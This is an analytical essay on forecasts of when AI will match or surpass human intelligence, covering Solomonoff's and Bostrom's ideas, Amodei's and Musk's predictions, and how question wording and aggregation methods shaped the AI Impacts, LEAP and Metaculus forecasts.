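The $c^2$ makes growth faster than exponential, and $c$ reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives $R = 0.1$ and puts the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. He considered infinity too high and settled for growth by a factor of at least 100. That would be the equivalent of a million computer scientists, still far fewer than all of humanity.

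He also gave a much wider range of dates, because they depended on someone first finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years.

Companies now spend far more on AI hardware than Solomonoff imagined. With $100 billion a year instead of $10 million, his equation puts the infinity point only two months after the start. That is hard to believe, because chip factories take years to build. The equation assumes that adding scientists makes computers cheaper immediately, and it leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build factories.

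### Bostrom's three forms and Amodei's country

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't specify whether the comparison is with individual humans or humans collectively. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system, including firms and scientific communities. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

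Of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, only the collective form must, by definition, outperform organisations. Speed alone would greatly increase the total amount of work done, and could make a single machine as productive as a large company on problems that mostly require thought. But a chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would probably still not discover calculus, so quality needs its own category.

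Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combines all three forms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Its owner could run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A country is much smaller than humanity, but a country of geniuses might well outperform the best human organisations at most kinds of research.

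Amodei's dates have become less precise. In January 2025 he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to Glenn Lockwood's public notes on superintelligence. In 2026 Amodei expected powerful AI in "much less than 5 years", and thought it might take another one to five years to spread through office work. Lockwood says superintelligence, like the Turing test, is "easy to define, hard to concretely assess".

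### Adding up workers

The number of workers that such a country would replace is easy to calculate. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 10 million copies of a model at 10 times human speed. The copies never sleep, so each one works about three times as many hours as a person with an eight-hour day:

$$10\text{ million} \times 10 \times 3 = 300\text{ million workers}.$$

The world's workforce is roughly 3.6 billion people, so the copies would add about a twelfth to it. To match the whole workforce, the company would need 120 million copies, or the same 10 million running at 120 times human speed.

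But the sum measures hours of work, and more hours do not always produce better results. One reason is that copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If they all try the same approach, the chance is still 1%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because developers can give them different instructions and add some randomness. People differ much more, because they have studied and seen different things and argued with different people.

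Another reason is that some steps have to wait for others. A hypothetical medical project might take a human team ten years: eight on work that can be divided among any number of people, one on reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and one on waiting for cells to grow. With unlimited copies of an AI working at 10 times human speed, the eight years would shrink to almost nothing and the year of reasoning to about five weeks, but the cells would still take a year to grow. The project would finish about nine times faster, and adding more copies would hardly help.

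Amodei expects powerful AI, which he likens to millions of geniuses, to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The speed-up would be only about tenfold because research would still have to wait for experiments, data and human institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says AI that can substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development "into years or months". Doing so in months would require experiments to delay research much less than Amodei expects in biology.

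Adding up workers can also give too low a figure. In an afterthought to his 1985 essay, Solomonoff argued that a machine with $n$ times the capacity of one scientist would be much more than $n$ times as productive, because human scientists can share only what they put into words, while the parts of one machine could have full access to each other's concepts. He therefore thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community by a factor of at least 3 to 10. Copies of today's language models mostly communicate in text, as people do, so this advantage is still largely hypothetical. If developers gave copies direct access to each other's knowledge, 300 million could be a serious underestimate.

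### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk has repeatedly given dates for AI smarter than any one human and for AI smarter than all humans combined. He did not yet distinguish the two in July 2020, when, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020), he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In 2023 he predicted superintelligence in five to six years, according to Entrepreneur (2024).

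Musk separated the two comparisons in a March 2024 post (quoted in Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). He repeated both forecasts in an interview the next month, provided the supply of electricity and hardware kept up (The Irish Times, 2024). In the same interview, he gave a slightly later date for AGI, which he defined as "smarter than the smartest human" (InDaily Queensland, *AI will be ‘smarter than the smartest human’ within next two years*, 2024). He has since given newer versions of the forecasts on a podcast (Telecomlive, *Elon Musk predicts big on AI*, 2025), at the World Economic Forum in Davos (PPC Land, 2026), and in an interview with The Economist (transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

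| Date of forecast | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Before mid-2025 ("humans") | Not stated | The Free Press Journal |
| March 2024 | 2025 | By 2029 | Inquirer |
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | Within 5 years (2029) | The Irish Times |
| April 2024 | Within 2 years ("the smartest human") | Not stated | InDaily Queensland |
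| 2025 | 2026 | By 2030 | Telecomlive |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | PPC Land |
| July 2026 | Not stated | In about 5 years (2031) | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| August 2026 | End of 2027, digital tasks only | Not stated | Marcus |

Three of the deadlines for beating an individual human have passed: mid-2025, the end of 2025 and April 2026. The mid-2025 forecast failed most clearly, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, could not store lasting memories, and few people would have called it vastly smarter than humans. Marcus judges that the forecast for the end of 2025 failed too, and says Musk did not reply to his two offers to bet a million dollars on such predictions. Marcus is a long-standing critic, but Musk's own later forecasts also suggest that the earlier ones failed. In January 2026 Musk still expected AI to overtake any individual human by the end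 of that year, so he evidently did not think it had happened in 2025. In August he put superhuman ability at digital tasks at the end of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with AI having passed the smartest human by April.

Musk's next deadline is the end of December 2026. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, so Musk could argue that it has outdone every living mathematician. Someone who takes "smarter than any one human" to cover every mental task could reply that the best models still make mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* that a careful child would avoid.

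Musk's forecast for when AI will surpass all humans combined has moved from 2029 to about 2031. He put the event five years away in 2024 and still "roughly five years" away in July 2026. None of these dates has arrived, so the forecasts could still come true. But he expected AI to surpass any individual human about four years before it surpassed everyone combined, and the delay in that earlier milestone is mild evidence against them.

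Even in 2031 it will be hard to tell whether Musk's forecast has come true, because he has worded it in ways that suggest different meanings. Marcus quotes him in April 2024 referring to "the total amount of sort of sentient compute", which sounds like total work. At Davos he spoke of AI smarter than "all of humanity collectively", which suggests a comparison with humanity's best joint efforts. In July 2026 he said AI would be able to do everything better than humans, "apart from being human perhaps". That could mean better than the best individual or better than the best organisation.

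No agreed test could show whether AI has met any of these definitions. IQ scores rank people against each other, so two scores of 100 don't add up to 200, and a "sum of human intelligence" has no unit. Computing power has a unit, but comparing it with people requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Solomonoff admitted that his figure for the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. In 2024 Musk said AI hardware was growing at least tenfold about every nine months, and at that rate a tenfold error would move the date by less than a year. The harder problem is that a datacenter could have more computing power than all human brains combined and still run a program that isn't very intelligent.

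### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI, which the site defines by a short list of tests, and the first superintelligent AI. It defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Physical tasks count, including professional sport, though the AI may design a different machine for each one. This definition again compares AI with the best individuals in each field, not with humanity's combined intelligence, and it is stricter than TED-AI because it includes physical tasks.

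In late October 2026, the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with quartiles at 8.45 and 117 months (almost ten years). Musk usually leaves four years between his two events, which is well inside this range, although his starting point is much more demanding than Metaculus's.

A Metaculus question that asks directly for the date of superintelligence would be a better source than a date calculated by adding medians from separate questions. Adding 28 months to the median for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the site's median for the first general AI system, although a superintelligent system should easily count as a general one. The forecasts may not really conflict, because medians of lopsided distributions don't add up, and the true median for the total is usually later than the sum. The questions also attract different people,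 with about five times as many answering the one on general AI.

On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, from only 35 forecasters. That is more than double the recent rate, but at that rate the world economy would still take about ten years to double. If these forecasters expect AI to be doing more work than all of humanity by then, they must also expect strong limits on growth.

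Company heads' forecasts became bolder in late 2026, but not much more precise. According to Lockwood, Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days would end in late 2032. In an interview published around the start of September 2026 and quoted by Marcus, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, and "now I think it may happen". He did not say how likely it was or what would count as superintelligence. Two months before the interview, he had announced that the singularity was already here.

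Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects AI models to overtake top experts in almost every field once developers deal with the remaining limits on experiments, data and feedback, but he gave no date. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) quotes his November post on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he considers the greatest intellectual feat in history. He argues that AI research is much less demanding, so the models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" and to improve themselves.

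Wang uses a narrow milestone, the hardest he can think of, as evidence for a broad threshold. The proof is strong evidence that reasoning ability will not be what holds AI back in many fields. It is weaker evidence about fields where answers take longer to check than a proof does, and what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for AI. Wang treats the remaining limits, such as having to wait for mice to age, as practical details, whereas for Amodei they are the reason a country of geniuses would speed up biology only about tenfold.

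## How question wording changes experts' answers

Experts forecast different dates depending on how a question is worded, even when the definition stays the same. This is called a framing effect. The best evidence of framing effects in AI forecasting comes from the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, because the researchers deliberately asked different people similar questions in different words. In 2023, two versions of the question about human-level AI produced medians of 2047 and 2116.

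### Who answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which reused most of the questions from 2016. In 2016 and 2022 the team contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, found email addresses for 20,066 authors and got 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025).

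In 2023 the researchers offered each person $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, after a test showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI would not be especially likely to reply.

Only 15% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and they could still differ from those who didn't. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked for differences using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which matters because companies build the most capable models. Few respondents were enthusiasts for the topic, as only 7.6%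 had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. This eases the concern about bias towards enthusiasts, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had not thought much about the question.

### How three answers become part of one curve

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast the date of either HLMI, which concerns every task, or full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. In 2023, the HLMI forecast used 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast used 774.

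For both events, half of the respondents got a "fixed-probabilities" version, in which they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half got a "fixed-years" version, in which they estimated the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept for consistency. Each person got the same version throughout the questionnaire.

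Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve that shows how the probability rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$'s fitted curve gives to the event happening by year $t$, the curve for all $n$ respondents is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

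and the headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents gave HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 would be the group's date, although only one of the three would give 2047 as their own median. With lopsided answers, the headline date can also differ from the middle one of everyone's median dates.

Averaging the years instead would have given a useless result, because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports that the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that figure. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because a "never" counts as 0% in every year.

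But averaging probabilities gives a lot of influence to a confident minority. When asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, at least half of respondents said 2% or less, yet the mean was 12%. So the survey's 10% date for FAOL, 2037, doesn't mean that a typical respondent gave it a 10% chance by then. Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead, but had very little confidence that this was an improvement.

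Adamczewski also criticised the use of the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point hardly changed the group's result.

These are the results as Grace and colleagues calculated them, with dashes where they give no date in their main comparison:

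| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: 10% chance by | – | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL: 10% chance by | – | – | 2037 |
| FAOL: 50% chance by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years between the two 50% dates | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Surveying more conferences in 2023 does not seem to explain the larger shift, since respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers that year as everyone else.

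The median for FAOL moved later by 28 years and then earlier by 48. These changes look large partly because the FAOL curve is so flat. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the HLMI curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and the FAOL curve takes 59. If respondents raised their probabilities by five percentage points, the HLMI date would move earlier by about three years and the FAOL date by about ten.

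### Older and newer surveys

In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Ten years later, AI Impacts' respondents gave about the same date for a 50% chance, under a much stricter definition of HLMI. Experts may have come to expect faster progress, or they may pay little attention to the details of a definition.

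In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* therefore warns that much of the 2019 data can't be compared directly with the results from 2016 and 2022.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. The newest published forecasts in the series are therefore three years old and predate the release of the first reasoning models.

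### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023, respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version of the question gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away. Those who got the fixed-years version put that date at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The same doubling appears in the answers before any curve fitting. When people were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, their median answer was 20. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Small probabilities show the same pattern. The first group's median answer for a 10% chance was five years, while the second group gave a median chance of 10% for ten years.

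Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible reason is that asking for the year by which something will have a 90% chance of having happened assumes that such a year exists. Respondents who doubt this have to type "never", which feels like a strong statement, whereas in the fixed-years version they can express the same doubt by typing a low probability. Respondents may also take the numbers in the question as a guide to what a normal answer looks like, so that a question about the next 40 years makes 40 years seem a reasonable time to wait.

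The two versions of the question produced dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still informative because both surveys used both versions. Even the fixed-years respondents of 2023, who gave the later date, expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the combined group had in 2022. The surveys therefore support the claim that researchers moved their forecasts earlier much better than they support any particular date.

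### Why FAOL comes so long after HLMI

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain, because the dates are in the wrong order. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and respondents should give it at least as high a probability for any year:

$$P(\text{FAOL by year } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by year } t).$$

The surveyed experts gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a much lower probability than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the same date. In 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%, the FAOL forecast is still slightly below 20%. This difference of about 30 percentage points is less startling than the 69-year gap between the dates when the two forecasts reach 50%, but it is still very large.

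Different people answered the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), so no respondent contradicted themselves. But they were assigned at random, and with so many respondents, the two groups should have held nearly the same opinions. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. It also appears in both versions of the question. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median answer of 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave medians of 30% and 2%. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap.

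Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," but respondents may still have counted the time employers take to adopt machines, as Sarma and colleagues did when they interpreted FAOL. The same respondents had just answered a question about retail salespeople, which used the same definition of "fully automatable". If they had been allowing many decades for adoption, their dates for that question should have been late too, but in the fixed-years version their median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years. Some respondents may have changed their interpretation when they reached the phrase "full automation of labor", but the word "occupation" alone did not make their dates late.

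The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable and predicted when that would happen. Someone who has just thought of midwives, for example, has a hard case in mind when asked about all occupations. Respondents who got the HLMI question read about "every task" in a single sentence, and may have imagined typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

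This would explain why experts gave such late dates only when the hardest occupations counted. It would also mean that the HLMI date is too early for the question as written, since "every task" includes everything a midwife does. AI Impacts could test the idea by asking some people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI. The existing surveys aren't enough to test it, because everyone who gave a date for FAOL had first answered the questions about particular occupations.

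Some respondents were certainly inattentive. In 2023, 206 people gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, so Grace and colleagues discarded those answers. But ordinary carelessness should make both sets of answers noisier, not push them decades apart in the same direction in three surveys. Inattention would produce the gap only if people overlooked "every" in one question and noticed "all" in the other. They might well do so after just going through a list of occupations, so inattention works best as part of the previous explanation. AI Impacts also tested its questions by having people think aloud while they answered, which makes a complete misreading less likely.

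Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for FAOL. But the disruption would have to be very likely to explain the gap. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 54.6% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 24.7% chance within 50. If $d$ is the chance of a disruption that prevents FAOL in that time, and nothing else separates the two events, then

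$$0.546 \times (1 - d) = 0.247,$$

which gives $d \approx 0.55$. The true figure would have to be higher still, because HLMI would have ten more years to arrive. It is hard to believe that AI researchers on average think science is more likely than not to suffer such a disaster.

Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A nurse, for example, has to notice what needs doing, decide what can wait and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Noticing and deciding are tasks too, so the definition of HLMI mostly covers them if read literally, but people answering dozens of questions in fifteen minutes may not read it that way.

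In the same surveys, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Someone who has worked for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance would, at the same speed, expect to need another 20. Calculated this way, the median was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This seems to support the earlier date, but the date for "every task" depends on the slowest area, and a median describes a typical one. The agreement may therefore be another sign that people who gave dates for HLMI were thinking of typical tasks.

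### Which date should people quote?

People tend to quote the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cited the 2023 survey. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would not learn that a very similar question had produced a date in the next century.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one, gives them equal weight and publishes a single forecast. Taking the median probability for each year gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Having a single forecast prevents people from choosing whichever date suits them. But if one of the questions misled its respondents, the combined forecast still partly reflects that error.

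Adamczewski's analysis is more useful for showing how widely the answers varied, which a single median hides. A quarter of the respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Adamczewski acknowledges that part of the spread comes from question wording, and that a purist might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. That description may be more accurate for the many respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before.

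### When a vote share became a probability

The first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025, had a different problem with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. No simple measurement could show which scenario had come true, so the institute planned to have the panelists judge at the end of 2030. The survey asked each panelist to predict what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress.

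The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally reported these figures as probabilities, as in the statement that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Critics objected that a vote share is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

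Two imaginary panelists could give the same answer while holding different beliefs. Carla is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. She answers 23%, although she gives that scenario no chance of being the best match. Dev thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. He could answer 23%, the average of the vote shares he expects, or 0%, the most likely vote share. The answers alone don't show how probable either of them thinks rapid progress is.

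One of the report's authors at first defended the original wording, arguing that the institute could describe the figures as the probability that reality would best match a scenario, with the panel as judge, as long as it added the words "best matching". The method also lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on questions that have no objective answer. But Carla's 23% is still not a probability, and in December 2025 the institute corrected both the report and the announcement. They now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match.

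The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even "slow progress" included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and there was no option for less progress. Panelists may have taken the label "slow" to mean that this was the least they should expect. The same author replied that people who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. This reply addresses the missing option, but not the label's possible effect on people who were unsure.

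### The panel's dates for AGI

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a better question. The panel was still the judge, but the question now described a definite event. Panelists gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

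The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave the event an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

If AGI arrives before 2100, experts give it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. They give an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 at all, so the overall chance is about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ by 2050 and $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ by 2065. It reaches 50% somewhere in between, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may have come from different people.

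These dates are surprisingly late compared with those from the AI Impacts survey. The panel's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI, since it doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than a person. The panelists also had two and a half more years of progress to consider. Yet even assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's date is three years later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI. Panelists also had to predict when a majority would agree, which could happen years after the first system met the definition. Nobody knows how either group would have answered the other's question.

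The panel's ratings of AI's future importance have risen somewhat. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The question is about AI's effects on society, so the ratings could rise even if the panelists' dates for AGI stayed the same.

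The panel's next survey dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), so the panel's latest published dates for AGI seem to be from the spring of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The panelists might give earlier dates now, especially since Todd found in October 2026 that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated the previous 18 months of progress (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

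## Using a list of tasks to stand for general ability

The expert panel will decide by vote whether AGI has arrived. Other forecasters instead write a list of tasks and count AI as generally able once it can do all of them. Each task is a narrow milestone with its own date, so a consistent forecast for the whole list can't be earlier than the forecast for any task on it.

AI completes a list when it manages the last task. If it can do 38 tasks out of 39, the list is unfinished, however early the 38 came. The date for the list is therefore the latest of the task dates, and the chance of completing it by a given year can't be higher than the chance of the least likely task. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the chances that AI can do each task by that year, then

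$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \le P(\text{all } n \text{ tasks}) \le \min_i p_i.$$

Suppose that AI has a 90% chance of completing one task by 2035, an 80% chance of completing a second and a 60% chance of completing a third. Out of ten equally likely futures, AI fails the first task in one, the second in two and the third in four. If the failures overlap as much as possible, AI fails at least one task in four futures, and the chance of completing the list is 60%. If they never overlap, it fails at least one task in seven futures, and the chance is 30%. If the tasks are independent, the chance is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6$, or about 43%.

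The range gets much wider with a long list. If 39 independent tasks each have a 95% chance of being completed, the chance of completing all of them is $0.95^{39}$, or about 14%. But better chips and training methods help with many tasks at once, so real tasks aren't independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that progress continues, giving each task a 99% chance, and a 20% chance that it stalls, giving each a 79% chance. Each task still has a 95% chance overall, but the chance of completing the list is now 54%. A forecaster who publishes only the 39 separate probabilities therefore leaves out information that readers need to calculate the chance of completing the whole list.

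If three independent tasks each have a median forecast date of 2040, there is a one-in-eight chance that AI can do all three by then, so the median date for the list is later than the median for any task on it.

### The tasks in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys are useful for testing this because the same researchers gave dates for a list of tasks and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The list had 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and 39 in the 2023 survey, and each respondent got four at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. The table gives the number of years from each survey to a 50% chance of feasibility.

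| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest task | Playing new levels of Angry Birds better than anyone (3 years) | Writing simple Python code |
| Latest task | Publishable research in mathematics (43.4 years) | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years) |
| HLMI | 45 years | 24 years |
| The job of AI researcher | 80 to 124 years, depending on region | Later than HLMI |

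In 2016 the tasks and HLMI were just about consistent. The latest task required AI to prove theorems good enough for the top journals, routinely and without help, and to think of the theorems too. Grace and colleagues put its date less than two years before the one for HLMI. The two dates fit together only on a strong assumption, since

$$P(\text{HLMI}) = P(\text{mathematics}) \times P(\text{everything else} \mid \text{mathematics}).$$

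Respondents gave both HLMI and research in mathematics about a 50% chance of being achieved by around 2060. For both forecasts to hold, they would have to believe that once machines could do research in mathematics, they could almost certainly do everything else as well, including nursing and plumbing. Only 31 people gave dates for the mathematics task, so the forecasts may also be close partly by luck.

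Their forecasts for AI research contradict their forecasts for HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the answers before any curve fitting. Asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the median respondent said 40 for HLMI and 50 for automating the job of AI researcher. HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, so AI research can't come later. The gap is wider in the fitted curves, which give 45 years for HLMI and at least 80 for AI researchers. Similarly, the median was 100 years for the single occupation that respondents expected to be among the last automated, but 90 years for all occupations together.

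Different people answered the questions about HLMI and about jobs, but that can't explain so large a difference, just as it couldn't for full automation of labor. The order is also strange. By Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, machines that could do AI research would help build machines for everything else, so AI research should be one of the earlier jobs to be automated.

In the 2023 survey, three items were forecast to arrive after HLMI: solving the famous open problem, the job of surgeon and the job of AI researcher. The later date for the open problem is consistent with the definition of HLMI, which requires machines only to be better than people at mathematics. People have failed to solve some of these problems for more than a century, so a machine could easily be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve them. The later dates for surgeons and AI researchers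 are harder to reconcile with HLMI, because people already do those jobs. When Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers about the last occupation to be automated, the largest group was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians. As AI researchers, the respondents may overestimate the difficulty of their own work because they know it well, or underestimate the difficulty of other jobs because they know less about them.

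The surveys are more reliable about which tasks are hard than about when AI will do them. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 expected AI to do either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. But four tasks were more than ten years away in both versions: mathematics research, the Putnam competition for mathematics students, writing a bestselling story, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document.

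One sign that respondents didn't work out their date for HLMI from the tasks is a difference between regions in 2016. Respondents with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Yet the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for truck driving, 10.2 and 10.6 years, so their views on that task don't explain the gap in their HLMI forecasts.

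The dates also moved differently between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for HLMI came 13 years closer, while the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys came closer by one year on average, and 11 of them moved further away. Among people who were asked for years, the estimated change in the forecast for publishable mathematics was zero, give or take seven years. HLMI may depend on harder things than the listed tasks, and the forecast for automating the work of AI researchers did come about 22 years closer in the same comparison. If so, the list leaves out the tasks that determine the date.

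It also matters whether forecasters can tell which task will be last. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026, three years after the survey, but it still can't wire a new house. AI has therefore done the task that looked last without being able to do every task on the list, let alone every task.

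### Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI

Respondents to the surveys never had to say that their list amounted to general ability. Forecasters on Metaculus do something closer to that. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) counts a system as weakly general if it can do four things, all of which should be easy for a typical person with a college education:

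1. pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots
2. score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take some common sense to understand
3. score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
4. learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play

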